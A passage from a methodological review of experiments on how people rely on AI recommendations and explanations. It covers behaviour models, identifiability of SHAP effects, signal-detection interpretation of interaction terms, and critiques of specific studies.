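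They describe q as a distribution for a population of diverse decision makers, but their formula doesn't estimate that diversity because it assumes that everyone who made the decisions in D shares one set of weights. The width of q therefore reflects uncertainty about the shared weights, and it would shrink if more people took part, even if they differed as much as before. A hierarchical model uses ω to estimate how much people differ.

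The difference matters most when people give a first answer, because the model discards the weights that contradict that answer. If q is narrow and the answer is unusual, there may be almost no weights left.

Li and colleagues estimate each person's shifts separately, without pooling. With an immediate recommendation, δ has six entries, one per fact, estimated from about 15 of the person's decisions. With a delayed recommendation, it has twelve, six for agreement and six for disagreement. As before, there is no finite best δ for someone who always accepts. A shared distribution for the shifts would solve this problem and give a direct estimate of how much people differ in their response to the AI.

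### What the person would have decided alone

A record of acceptances mixes persuasion with agreement. Suppose a person would have given the AI's answer anyway with probability a, and switches to it with probability r when their own answer differs. Then

P(accept) = a + (1 − a)·r

If someone accepts 80% of recommendations and would have agreed with 60% of them unaided, r is 0.20/0.40, or 0.50. If they would have agreed with 75%, r is 0.05/0.25, or 0.20. A modest error in estimating their independent judgement thus leads to a large error in estimating the AI's influence.

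One way to obtain that judgement is to predict it from other people's unaided decisions. For the loan study, Wang and colleagues ran a pilot in which 211 people each judged 40 loans from a set of 300 and stated their confidence in each answer, from 50% to 100%. This gave about 28 opinions per loan. The researchers averaged these and trained a neural network to predict the average person's answer and confidence from the seven facts about each loan. In cross-validation, the network predicted the average person's answer correctly 78.3% of the time, and its confidence estimates were off by an average of 5.6 percentage points.

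The main experiment used loans that no pilot participant had seen, so every independent judgement in the loan models is the network's prediction. Many of the network's errors are probably on loans where opinion was evenly split, which would make them less harmful, but a participant can still disagree with the average person. Such noise usually makes an estimated effect too small, so people's own opinions may influence acceptance more than the fitted model implies. This method has the great advantage of leaving the main task undisturbed, and any existing record of unaided decisions could replace the pilot.

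Asking people for their answer first is more direct because it records each person's own judgement of each case. But it can change the behaviour under study, since people who have just committed to an answer may think harder about the case or defend that answer. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which delaying the recommendation reduced overreliance but possibly increased underreliance. A weight estimated this way may therefore not apply to a display that shows everything at once.

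Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, tested both procedures by having people sort noisy photographs into 16 categories, such as dog or clock. Each participant had advice from one of three AI classifiers. With the least, middle and most accurate classifier, participants who saw the advice at once were right 57%, 62% and 68% of the time, and those who answered first ended up at 56%, 61% and 65%. Statistical tests gave no evidence of a difference between the procedures, but with 20 to 25 people per group, they could easily have missed a small one. Similar accuracy also doesn't prove similar reliance, because one group could reject more correct advice and make up for it by accepting less incorrect advice.

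The main aim of Tejeda and colleagues was to infer the independent judgement. The 60 participants who saw advice at once classified 192 images with the AI's help and 64 without it. The researchers modelled the unaided answers with a formula from educational testing:

log-odds of a correct unaided answer = discrimination × ability − difficulty

Each person has an ability, and each image has a difficulty and a discrimination, which is how sharply it separates able people from less able ones. The person's 64 unaided answers provide an estimate of their ability, and other people's unaided answers, a median of 15 per image, provide an estimate of how hard each image is. Together, these estimates give the probability that the person would have classified a given image correctly on their own, even if they only saw it with the AI's advice.

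For a decision with two labels, suppose ability is 1.5, difficulty 0.5 and discrimination 1. The log-odds of a correct unaided answer are then 1, and its probability is 0.73. The person's own answer would therefore agree with the AI with probability 0.73 if the AI is right and 0.27 if it is wrong. With r = 0.5, the formula gives acceptance probabilities of 0.87 and 0.64 respectively. The formula sums over the cases where the person would have agreed and disagreed with the AI, so the analyst doesn't need to know what the person thought on a particular trial.

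Tejeda and colleagues let r depend on the AI's confidence and the person's confidence, which they also had to infer. Each person therefore has twelve values of r, with an average of 16 assisted trials for each. Only trials on which the person would have disagreed with the AI help to estimate r, so the researchers used a hierarchical model.

They then compared the inferred switching rates with those of the 75 people who had answered first, whose switching was visible. In both sets of rates, people switched more often when they were unsure, when the AI was confident and when the classifier was more accurate, although some of the numbers differed. This is good evidence that the method works for everyday photographs, for which people have a sound sense of their own ability and can learn from feedback after each trial. However, the displays had no explanations, and the method still requires some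 unaided decisions.

The formula also assumes that people who agree with the AI always keep their answer, so acceptance can never fall below a. An explanation could break this assumption. Someone who would have answered "above $50,000" might reject that answer after seeing that the AI relied on gender to reach it. A model for displays with explanations would need a second parameter for switching away from the AI's answer.

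### Why the effect of an explanation is hard to isolate

An explanation is a function of the case and the AI. If every participant works with the same AI and the same explanation method, two people who see different explanations are also looking at different cases. When they decide differently, the reason could be either the explanations or the facts of the cases.

The problem is clearest for an AI whose output is itself a weighted sum of independent features. Each SHAP score is then the AI's weight for that feature multiplied by the feature's distance from its average. In the three-term income model from the first section, the education score would always be e₁ = 0.09·x₁, so that

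0.4·x₁ + 5·e₁ = (0.4 + 0.45)·x₁ = 0.85·x₁

A weight of 0.85 on education and 0 on its bar gives exactly the same predictions as a weight of 0 on education and 9.4 on the bar. No amount of data from this display could therefore distinguish people who ignore the bar from people who look only at the bar.

More complex AI models give different education scores to people with the same education, depending on their other facts. This makes the effects somewhat easier to tell apart, but some of the problem remains because a flexible behaviour model can learn these combinations of facts from x alone.

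The scores are also tied to the recommendation. SHAP scores sum to the AI's output minus its average output, and the AI recommends "above" when the output exceeds 0.5. If the average is 0.5, the sum is positive exactly when the recommendation is "above", so the overall direction of the bars and the direction of the recommendation are the same variable. If the average is 0.24, the sum has to exceed 0.26 before the AI recommends "above". Trials with profiles whose scores sum to between 0 and 0.26 help separate the two effects, because the bars are positive overall but the recommendation is negative.

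If the display includes confidence, the difficulty arises whatever the average is. For a SHAP explanation of the AI's probability,

yᵐ(cᵐ − 0.5) = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) + b − 0.5

where b is the average output. In the opening trial, both sides equal 0.20. A weighted sum that includes a constant, yᵐ, yᵐcᵐ and all the scores therefore has no unique solution. An analyst could add 1 to the weight of every score, subtract 1 from the weight of yᵐcᵐ, adjust the constant and the weight of yᵐ, and get identical predictions. The data can still show whether people respond more to one bar than to another, but not how much they respond to the bars overall.

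### Breaking the link

Better statistics can't solve this problem, since the display itself lacks the variation. Experimenters have to create it.

Li and Yin did so by randomly hiding some scores and amplifying others. One participant might see the married executive with an education bar of +0.09, another with no education bar and a third with a bar of +0.18. The facts and the recommendation are the same, so a consistent difference in their decisions must come from the bar. However, each participant received only one kind of explanation (SHAP, LIME or altered), so only part of the data has this independent variation. Hiding and amplifying change the length of a bar but never its direction. The model's predictions for reversed bars therefore depend on the natural variation in the scores, including cases where SHAP and LIME give a score opposite signs.

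Another approach is to withhold the recommendation so that it can't influence people directly, as Li and colleagues did for the group that saw only highlights. This separates the effects more cleanly when the highlights show no direction, because people who see signed bars could work out the recommendation by adding up the scores. People may also respond differently to an explanation when they see a recommendation with it. Measuring this difference requires four groups: no help, recommendation alone, explanation alone, and both. Li and colleagues had the first three. Bauer and colleagues' investment game had no explanation-only condition, and all of Li and Yin's participants saw both a recommendation and an explanation.

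Random assignment makes these groups similar on average, so a difference between them reflects the display. We can't tell which bar had an effect, because the whole explanation varies at once. Random assignment can also separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the case. Tejeda and colleagues' participants each worked with one of three classifiers, which sometimes gave different advice about the same image.

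Altering an explanation makes it inaccurate. Hiding the score for education wrongly implies that education made no difference to the AI, and amplifying it means that the scores no longer account for the output. Participants who notice that the bars don't fit the recommendation may stop trusting all of them, and the analyst would then underestimate the effect of genuine bars. Participants who don't notice are making decisions with false information, which may be tolerable for archived census records but not for real patients. The experimenter can instead vary the explanation method, since SHAP and LIME can give different bars for the same prediction without any tampering. However, this variation is smaller, and the experimenter can't choose which bars differ.

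### Checking a fitted model

A model that fits old choices well may still predict new ones badly, so analysts test it on data they held out. Which data they hold out determines what the test measures. Wang and colleagues split the participants into five groups and predicted each group's decisions from the other four, which tests how well the model predicts new people's decisions. Li and colleagues split each person's decisions in half, so their test covers only people whose other decisions were used to fit the model. Li and Yin used five-fold cross-validation but don't say whether they held out people or trials.

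When a model is tested on held-out participants, the test set can still contain cases from the training data. In the loan study, about eight people in each penalty condition judged each loan, so the held-out participants mostly saw loans that were also in the training data. A logistic regression with nine inputs can't memorize a thousand loans, but a large neural network might learn what people usually answer for a particular profile, and its accuracy would then drop on new profiles.

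The choice of score matters too, because accuracy depends only on whether the predicted probability was on the right side of 0.5, whereas negative log-likelihood also depends on how far it was from what happened. If a person accepts, a predicted acceptance probability of 0.45 adds 0.80 to the total negative log-likelihood and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, although each counts as one mistake when calculating accuracy.

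Models with the same accuracy can have very different log-likelihoods. In Li and colleagues' group with immediate recommendations, logistic regression and the neural network both predicted 75.3% of decisions correctly, but the network had a much worse negative log-likelihood. The likelihood is the better guide for estimating expected overreliance, because expected overreliance is an average of predicted probabilities.

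Both scores are hard to interpret without a simple baseline, such as "always accept". That rule works as a baseline for accuracy but not for likelihood, because it gives rejection a probability of zero, so a single rejection makes the negative log-likelihood infinite. A fair baseline for likelihood predicts the average acceptance rate on every trial. If people accept 75% of the time, its negative log-likelihood is 0.562 per trial. Where people give a first answer, predicting that nobody changes their mind is often a stronger baseline. Li and colleagues report neither baseline, and their accuracy for delayed recommendations is hard to judge without knowing how often participants kept their first answer.

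To test whether the explanation affects people's decisions, the analyst removes e and its products from the model, refits it and compares the two versions on held-out data. This test can miss a real effect, because if the facts carry the same information as the bars, the smaller model will predict just as well. The bars can also improve predictions without affecting anyone. For example, if income rises with age until about 50 and then falls, the AI's age score will follow this curve, but most people already expect this pattern. If the behaviour model allows only a straight-line effect of age, including the score will improve its predictions by supplying the missing curve.

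An analyst can detect this second error by studying people who never saw an explanation. The analyst computes the bars they would have seen and adds them to the model of their choices. Any improvement in the model's fit must come from the case, because these people had no bars to respond to. Only a larger improvement among people who saw the bars is evidence that the explanation had an effect. Li and colleagues' unaided group would suit this test.

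Wilson and Collins recommend testing parameter recovery before interpreting any weight. The analyst chooses the weights, simulates choices from the model for the same trials as in the experiment, fits the model to the simulated choices and compares the estimates with the chosen weights. An analyst who can't recover the weights of simulated people who follow the model exactly won't recover those of real people. Repeating this many times also reveals parameters that trade off against each other. With a linear AI and unaltered SHAP scores, simulations with a high estimate for the weight on education would have a low estimate for the weight on its bar. In the loan model, the analyst would recover the product kγ but not k or γ separately.

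Wilson and Collins also show that leaving a habit out of a model can distort the estimates of other parameters, even when the habit itself is of no interest. In a simulated learning task where people preferred one of two buttons, recovery of the other parameters improved greatly once the model included that preference. The unaided model in the diabetes study, as Li and colleagues write it, has no constant term, so if someone tends to answer "no diabetes" whatever the facts, the model can only represent this as lower weights on the facts.

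Simulations can also test the comparison between models. The analyst generates data from each model in turn and records which one fits best. In one example by Wilson and Collins, with five models and noisy choices, the method always identified random responding when it had generated the data. But when random responding fitted best, the probability that it had generated the data was only 54%, since noisy versions of the other models looked random too. Some of the participants whom Rawshan and colleagues classed as guessing at random could likewise have been following another model noisily.

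Even the best-fitting model may miss the behaviour under study. Wilson and Collins therefore advise simulating choices from the fitted model and analysing them exactly like the real data. For AI-assisted decisions, the natural test is whether the simulated people overrely and underrely on the AI as much as the real ones do. A model that predicts acceptance with probability 0.75 on every trial can have a fairly high likelihood, but its simulated people accept wrong recommendations as often as right ones.

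## What interactions between explanations and predictions show about reliance

Once a behaviour model has passed these checks, its interaction terms can show when an explanation changes reliance. But researchers use "interaction between explanation and prediction" to mean at least four different things.

| Interaction | Positive value | Zero | Negative value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation shown × AI right | The explanation raises acceptance more when the AI is right | It changes acceptance equally for right and wrong advice | It raises acceptance more when the AI is wrong |
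| Direction of the bars × recommendation | Bars that support the recommendation raise acceptance | The direction of the bars makes no difference | Bars that contradict the recommendation raise acceptance |
| Score × value of its feature | The higher a fact's score, the more the fact counts towards +1 | A fact has the same weight whatever its score | The higher a fact's score, the less the fact counts towards +1 |
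| Explanation shown × prior agreement | The explanation raises acceptance more among people who already agreed with the AI | It affects both groups equally | It raises acceptance more among people who disagreed |

The outcome is choosing +1 for the row on feature values and accepting the AI's prediction for the other rows. The sign in one row doesn't determine the sign in another. For example, an explanation might mainly persuade people who disagreed with the AI (a negative interaction with prior agreement) and still persuade them more often when the AI is right.

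### Choosing a label and accepting advice

The sign of a term also depends on whether the analyst models which label people choose or whether they accept the AI's recommendation. Let η be the log-odds of choosing +1. The log-odds of accepting are η if the AI recommends +1 and −η if it recommends −1, so they equal yᵐη, where yᵐ is the recommended label.

Take a model in which s is the sum of the scores, so that a positive s means the bars lean towards +1:

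η = a + b·yᵐ + d·s + g·yᵐ·s

Multiplying by yᵐ gives the log-odds of accepting. Since yᵐ·yᵐ is always 1, the result is

yᵐη = b + a·yᵐ + d·yᵐ·s + g·s

The weight on the recommendation, b, is now the constant and measures a general tendency to accept. The old constant, a, measured a preference for the label +1 and now measures the difference between accepting "above" and accepting "below" recommendations. The main effect of the bars, d, is now an interaction, and the interaction, g, is now a main effect. Two analysts with the same data could therefore correctly report opposite findings, one that the bars have a main effect and no interaction with the recommendation, and the other that they have an interaction and no main effect.

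For the three-term income model from the first section, the log-odds of accepting are 0.8 + 0.4·yᵐx₁ + 5·yᵐe₁. An education score of +0.09 therefore adds 0.45 to the log-odds when the AI recommends "above" and subtracts 0.45 when it recommends "below". If an analyst models acceptance without multiplying the score by yᵐ, these effects can cancel over a balanced set of cases, and the analyst would conclude that the score has no effect although it influences every decision. Multiplying by yᵐ also turns the product x⊙e into a three-way interaction between the fact, its score and the recommendation.

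If the AI always makes the same recommendation, the data cannot show whether participants followed it or already leaned towards that answer. In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) showed participants only cases that the AI had labelled positive (income above $50,000), because people who process alerts see only those. A participant who often answered "above $50,000" may have trusted the AI or may have thought that most people earn that much.

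### Accepting more advice and telling right from wrong

Signal-detection theory distinguishes how well people tell right advice from wrong from how readily they accept advice of any kind. Suppose each recommendation seems credible to some degree, and a person accepts it if its credibility exceeds a threshold t. Right recommendations have an average credibility of m₁ and wrong ones an average of m₀. If credibility varies around these averages with a logistic distribution, then

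log-odds of accepting right advice = m₁ − t

log-odds of accepting wrong advice = m₀ − t

The difference between the two lines is m₁ − m₀, the person's ability to discriminate. An explanation that only lowers the threshold adds the same amount to both lines, so its interaction with whether the AI is right is zero. The interaction differs from zero only if discrimination changes.

Suppose an explanation raises acceptance from 80% to 88% when the AI is right and from 50% to 62% when it is wrong. In percentage points, the gain is larger for wrong advice (12 against 8). In log-odds, it is larger for right advice (0.61 against 0.49), because each percentage point corresponds to a larger change in log-odds when the rate is already high. Discrimination, the difference in log-odds between accepting right and wrong advice, therefore rises slightly, from 1.39 to 1.50. A logistic regression would give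 a positive interaction, while an analysis of percentages would give a negative one. With normal distributions, which are more usual in signal detection, the gains are 0.33 for right advice and 0.31 for wrong advice, so even the small improvement in discrimination depends partly on the assumed distribution.

Percentage points are still the right unit for measuring the consequences. If the AI is right 75% of the time, the explanation in this example raises the share of correct decisions by 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 12 = 3 points. If the AI is right 60% of the time, the share doesn't change, and at 50% it falls by two points. So an explanation can improve accuracy simply by making people accept more advice from an AI that is more accurate than they are.

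*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out this weakness in many early experiments. One of its examples is *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), in which people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. They were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time, so anything that persuaded people to defer to it would have counted as an improvement.

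Many studies model whether the decision was correct, which again changes what the terms mean. With two labels, a decision is correct if it accepts right advice or rejects wrong advice. Let r be +1 if the AI is right and −1 if it is wrong, and suppose an explanation adds κ + λr to the log-odds of accepting the advice, where κ is a general rise in acceptance and λ is a gain in discrimination between right and wrong advice. The log-odds of being correct are r times the log-odds of accepting, so the explanation adds κr + λ to them. In a model of correctness, the explanation's main effect therefore measures the gain in discrimination, and its interaction with the AI being right measures the general rise in acceptance. These roles are reversed in a model of acceptance.

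### Written explanations of used-car prices

The largest 2026 experiments used written explanations instead of feature attributions. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. Each participant saw 16 listings with photographs, technical details and advice from GPT-5.1, which was right for 12 of the listings. The researchers varied whether the overall advice came with a short written explanation and whether it came with two separate assessments, one based on the photographs and one on the technical details.

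| Display | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice only | 68% | 56% | 61.8% |
| With separate assessments | 72% | 64% | 63.1% |
| With explanation | 72% | 60% | 63.9% |
| With both | 77% | 65% | 66.9% |

Averaged over both kinds of advice display, explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6% and of wrong advice from 60.0% to 62.3%. Only the first change was statistically significant, but the interaction, which directly tests whether the two changes differ, was not significant. Its estimate was about 0.14 in log-odds, with a standard error of 0.165 and a 95% interval from about −0.18 to 0.46.

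The interval for the interaction includes zero, but it also includes values well above 0.23, the estimated effect of explanations on right advice, so the non-significant result does not show that the effects are equal. Explanations may have made people slightly worse at telling right advice from wrong, made no difference or helped them considerably. The estimate therefore does not support Mishra and colleagues' conclusion that explanations did not improve this ability. Each participant saw only four pieces of wrong advice, which limits the estimate's precision.

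They also report that explanations significantly increased "appropriate reliance", by which they mean correct decisions, by 0.145 in log-odds. In the formula above, their separate estimates for right and wrong advice imply a κ of about 0.16 and a λ of about 0.07. Since right advice outnumbered wrong advice three to one, the average of κr + λ is 0.5κ + λ, or about 0.15, which is close to the reported estimate. A little over half of the effect on correct decisions therefore came from people accepting more advice in general.

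The separate assessments are a coarse version of bars that all point the same way or point in different directions. When the two assessments agreed, showing them raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and of wrong advice from 62.5% to 75.0%. When they disagreed, showing them had almost no effect. Agreement did not indicate whether the advice was right, because the researchers had chosen listings so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. Participants still treated agreement as confirmation, even though both assessments came from the same AI. They received no feedback that could have shown them it was uninformative, though agreement might be informative in real use.

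### Persuasive explanations

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, varied how persuasively an AI's predictions were explained. They asked 320 people to predict either whether someone had a high income or whether a student would pass a course. A quarter saw only the AI's prediction. The others also saw an explanation that GPT-4o wrote in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Everyone judged 20 test cases and learned after each one whether their answer was right.

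Acceptance differed between the four groups (p = 0.03), most clearly between neutral explanations and no explanation. Extremely persuasive explanations had less effect, perhaps because their exaggerated language put people off. Accuracy did not differ significantly (p = 0.44).

Marusich and colleagues compared cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong to find out why accuracy hadn't risen with acceptance. Acceptance of wrong predictions had risen at least as much as acceptance of right ones, and they suggest that explanations made people less discerning. But this was an exploratory comparison of percentages, and they reported no test of the interaction. People without explanations already accepted right predictions more often than wrong ones. If their acceptance rate for wrong predictions was closer to 50% than their rate for right ones, the same shift in log-odds for both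 would raise the rate for wrong predictions by more percentage points without changing discernment in the signal-detection sense.

The flat accuracy is also weak evidence of worse discernment. The AI was right about 70% of the time, so if people accepted both right and wrong predictions five points more often, accuracy would rise by only two points. With 80 people per type of explanation and 20 decisions each, the standard error of the difference in accuracy between two groups is at least 1.6 points, so the study could easily have missed a two-point gain.

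### Prediction first, explanation second

Showing the prediction and the explanation one after the other separates their effects within a single decision. In the first of three experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 27 students solve visual puzzles with eight possible answers. The students first answered alone, then could change their answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a text by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap, a form of feature importance that showed how much the AI's output changed when the researchers covered each part of the image.

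Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the prediction and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence on a five-point scale instead stayed at about 3.6 after the prediction and rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

The effect of the explanation on whether people answered correctly did not differ significantly between right and wrong AI predictions. The odds ratio for the interaction was 0.83, with a 95% interval from 0.37 to 1.86, which is too wide to rule out a large difference in either direction. Because the outcome was being correct, this interaction mainly tests whether explanations made people accept more predictions, rather than whether they helped people spot mistakes. (The correspondence is only approximate, because with eight possible answers someone can reject a wrong answer and choose another wrong one.) Accuracy is more informative about whether people spotted mistakes. With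 explanations, it stayed at 33.7% when the AI was wrong and fell from 64.8% to 62.0% when the AI was right, so there was no sign that explanations helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones.

The design measures what an explanation adds for people who have already answered twice. Someone who sees the explanation together with the prediction might use it differently. In their other two experiments, Cohen and colleagues therefore showed everything at once, with 20 people per condition and an AI that was right on six of ten questions. One experiment used the visual puzzles again. People with text explanations accepted 84.2% of right answers but corrected only 16.2% of wrong ones, compared with 75.8% and 37.5% for people who saw the AI's probability for each answer. That looks like a lower threshold for accepting, although neither measure differed significantly across the four displays.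 The last experiment used logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with these results:

| Display | Accepts right answers | Corrects wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| With a probability for each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| With a text written by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| With a text written by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% |

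Here people with the ChatGPT-5 texts did better on both measures, which a lower threshold can't explain. The prompt asked for a sentence or two on every answer choice, so the texts may have helped people work out the answer for themselves as well as judge the AI's. Overall accuracy was much higher with the texts (72.5%) than with the AI's answer alone (48.5%). The evidence on corrections is less certain, because the paper reports the same test statistic for corrections as for accuracy, and one of the two is probably a copying error.

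### Earlier results with feature attributions

The experiments that used attributions date from 2019 to 2023. Bansal and colleagues chose their cases so that the AI was about as accurate as people working alone. Some participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, with LIME scores highlighting the words that had influenced the AI. Others answered LSAT questions accompanied by explanations written by an expert. Each condition had about 100 people, and the comparison group saw the AI's recommendation and confidence.

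Explanations of the recommended answer made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any task. For beer reviews and LSAT questions, people with explanations did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, as they would if they had accepted more of its recommendations. For book reviews, they did about 5% better when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on books were obvious to most people, who then learned to rely on it less. So when the AI is wrong, the same kind of highlighting can lower people's accuracy on one set of reviews and raise it on another.

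One of their displays highlighted words that supported the AI's label and, when the AI's confidence was below its median, also words that supported the other label. In these low-confidence cases, people who saw both agreed with the AI less often than people who saw only the supporting words. Evidence against a recommendation can therefore make people less inclined to accept it. But their overall accuracy did not improve, since doubting the AI helps only if people then find the right answer.

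In their first experiment, Weerts and colleagues had 102 students judge ten income profiles from the AI's confidence and five facts, then judge each profile again with SHAP bars added. Accuracy was 59% without the bars and 61% with them. Unlike most studies that find no effect, this one also used an equivalence test to check whether the difference was small enough to ignore. The margin was set in advance at five percentage points, and the data ruled out a larger difference. However, the test treats 978 pairs of answers from about 100 people as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

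The result is also weak evidence about how often people accept the AI's alerts, because if half the alerts are false, accepting more of them indiscriminately doesn't change accuracy.

In Weerts and colleagues' second experiment, 57 people judged whether students would pass mathematics and gave reasons for each answer. For one student, the number of absences had a bar of +0.08, and 2 of 20 answers mentioned it when no bars were shown, compared with 11 of 29 when they were. For another, the wish to go on to higher education had a bar of −0.08, and mentions rose from 1 of 17 answers to 8 of 27. This suggests that long bars draw attention to a fact whichever way they point, an effect that the simple product of score and feature value can't represent. The evidence is only suggestive, because Weerts and colleagues looked closely at just those words whose frequency differed by more than 20 percentage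 points, and with so few answers per student, some differences that large will arise by chance.

### What people thought before seeing the AI

A wrong recommendation can contradict what a person thinks or repeat the person's own mistake, and an explanation may work differently in each situation. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, recorded enough to separate them. In their income task, 13 people judged 16 profiles alone and later judged them again with the AI's predictions. For half of the profiles the display included LIME bars, and for the other half it included two similar people from the training data, with their true incomes and what the AI had predicted for them. The counts in the paper give these acceptance rates:

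| First answer | AI | With LIME bars | With similar people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the AI's | Right | 44 of 48 (92%) | 47 of 47 (100%) |
| Same as the AI's | Wrong | 24 of 25 (96%) | 15 of 21 (71%) |
| Different from the AI's | Right | 12 of 17 (71%) | 12 of 18 (67%) |
| Different from the AI's | Wrong | 8 of 14 (57%) | 9 of 18 (50%) |

If we ignore whether the AI was right, the type of explanation hardly interacts with prior agreement. People who had agreed with the AI accepted its prediction 93% of the time with bars and 91% with similar people, and people who had disagreed accepted it 65% and 58% of the time. The largest difference is in the second row, where the person and the AI had made the same mistake. People almost never noticed the mistake with bars, but corrected it in six of 21 cases with similar people. In five of those six, the AI had been wrong about both of the similar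 people shown.

The same counts show how far each display moved people towards the AI. With bars, the share of answers that matched the AI's rose from 74% to 86% when the AI was right and from 64% to 82% when it was wrong. With the display of similar people, the share rose from 72% to 91% when the AI was right and from 54% to 62% when it was wrong. In log-odds, bars moved people slightly more towards wrong predictions than right ones (0.94 against 0.79), while the display of similar people moved them far more towards right predictions (1.33 against 0.32).

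These numbers are small, and no group saw the prediction without an explanation. The table can therefore compare explanations that used bars with those that used similar people, but it can't show whether bars were better or worse than no explanation. Participants also thought aloud during the second round, which may have made them more careful than usual.

The recordings suggest why the displays had different effects. People who felt sure of the answer discounted the AI, while people who felt unsure looked for a flaw in the explanation and often deferred to the AI if they found none. A display that included the AI's mistakes on similar cases made flaws easy to see. With bars, participants could find a flaw only by disagreeing with the size or direction of a score, or by noticing that the scores for and against nearly cancelled out, which few did.

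Cohen and colleagues also found that when a student's first answer to a visual puzzle differed from the AI's, each extra point of confidence on the five-point scale reduced the odds of switching to the AI's answer by about 42%. This relationship looked similar with texts and heatmaps, but the interval for the interaction (an odds ratio from 0.56 to 1.59) is again wide enough to include a sizeable difference.

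Weerts and colleagues also tested prior agreement with the *explanation*, expecting the bars to help more when they matched intuition. Before their second experiment, they asked 20 other students how much each fact should raise or lower a pupil's chance of passing, and correlated the answers with the SHAP scores. The estimated interaction between the bars and this correlation was 0.70, with a 95% interval from −1.98 to 3.38. For two cases whose correlations differ by 0.5, the effect of the bars could differ by −1 to +1.7 in log-odds. The outcome was again whether participants were correct, so the estimate doesn't show whether people accept more predictions when an explanation matches their intuition.

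### The cost of checking

One account of these mixed results is that people check an explanation only when it is worth the effort. Chen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Vasconcelos and others, in which people weighed the effort of engaging with an explanation against simply deferring to the AI. Suppose, for example, that the AI is wrong 25% of the time, checking its explanation exposes a mistake 60% of the time and never casts doubt on good advice, and each mistake costs the person ten cents. Checking is then worth 0.25 × 0.60 × 10 = 1.5 cents per case. Someone who would pay more than that to avoid the effort does better not to check.

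On this account, an explanation helps people tell correct predictions from wrong ones if reading it is easier than solving the case unaided and if it contains a test that a wrong answer would fail. A text that goes through every answer to a logic question may meet both conditions. When the explanation is a chart of seven bars for a census profile, the reader still has to decide whether +0.14 is a reasonable score for an occupation, so it may meet neither. If people don't check the prediction, the explanation can only affect how readily they accept it, for instance by making the AI look competent.

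The account doesn't cover explanations that distract people who engage with them. Mishra and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which seeing how a model reached its prediction could make people less likely to notice large errors, because they concentrated on the model's reasoning rather than the case.

### Withholding predictions and explanations separately

None of these experiments can show whether a prediction and an explanation reinforce each other or one replaces the other, because that requires the four groups described in the previous section. The table uses invented numbers to show the share of people in each group who choose +1 when the AI's answer is +1.

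| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 50% | 60% |
| Recommendation | 70% | 72% |

In log-odds, the recommendation alone adds 0.85 and the explanation alone adds 0.41. If the two effects added up, people who saw both would have log-odds of 1.25, meaning 78% would choose +1. Their actual log-odds are 0.94, so the interaction is −0.31, and the explanation partly replaces the recommendation. If 85% of them had chosen +1, the interaction would have been +0.48, and the two would have reinforced each other.

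Without the group that sees only the explanation, the analyst would know only that adding an explanation to the recommendation moved people from 70% to 72%. That small change could mean that people ignore explanations, or that the explanation persuades them but mostly repeats information in the recommendation. A designer might address the first problem by making the explanation more prominent, but the second requires changing its content.

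Mishra and colleagues ran a two-by-two experiment, but it crossed explanations with separate assessments, and everyone saw the overall advice. Marusich and colleagues, Cohen and colleagues, and Bansal and colleagues also never showed an explanation without a prediction.

People can infer the recommendation from signed bars, so the bars inevitably replace it to some extent. Highlights without a direction avoid this, but using them means testing a different explanation. The analyst also needs separate tables for right and wrong advice, because an explanation that reinforces every recommendation, not only the right ones, may just make people accept more advice without helping them.

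Such an experiment would have to be large. The interaction is a difference between two differences, and with equal groups, its standard error is twice that of the average effect of an explanation. In the used-car experiment, the standard errors were 0.148 for the interaction between explanations and separate assessments and 0.074 for explanations alone. To estimate the interaction as precisely as the average effect, the researchers would have needed about 960 participants instead of 240.

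## Comparing fitted behaviour with the best possible use of the information

A fitted weight measures how strongly people respond to a recommendation or a bar, but not whether they respond too much or too little. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) reports a fitted weight on the AI of 0.285, about a quarter of what a perfectly rational person would give it. The AI's help still raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, so neither the weight nor the gain alone would have shown that people were using the AI too little.

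To judge the weight, the analyst needs a benchmark, usually an imaginary decision-maker who sees the same screen as the participant, knows how cases, recommendations and outcomes are related, and always picks the option with the highest expected payoff.

### Two reference points

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, apply this idea to people who first answer alone and then see the AI's recommendation. The final choice, a, is either to follow the AI or to keep one's own answer, and S(a) is the payoff. They calculate two scores:

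R₀ = max E[S(a)]

R = E[max E[S(a) | v]]

where v is everything the person can see, including their own answer. For the baseline, R₀, the ideal decision-maker must make the same choice in every case, so R₀ is the score of the AI alone or of the person alone, whichever is higher. For the benchmark, R, they can choose afresh in each case. The difference, Δ = R − R₀, is what it is worth to know when to follow the AI.

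Guo and colleagues define the reliance level only for cases where the two answers differ:

γ = P(yʰ = yᵐ | yᵐ ≠ own answer)

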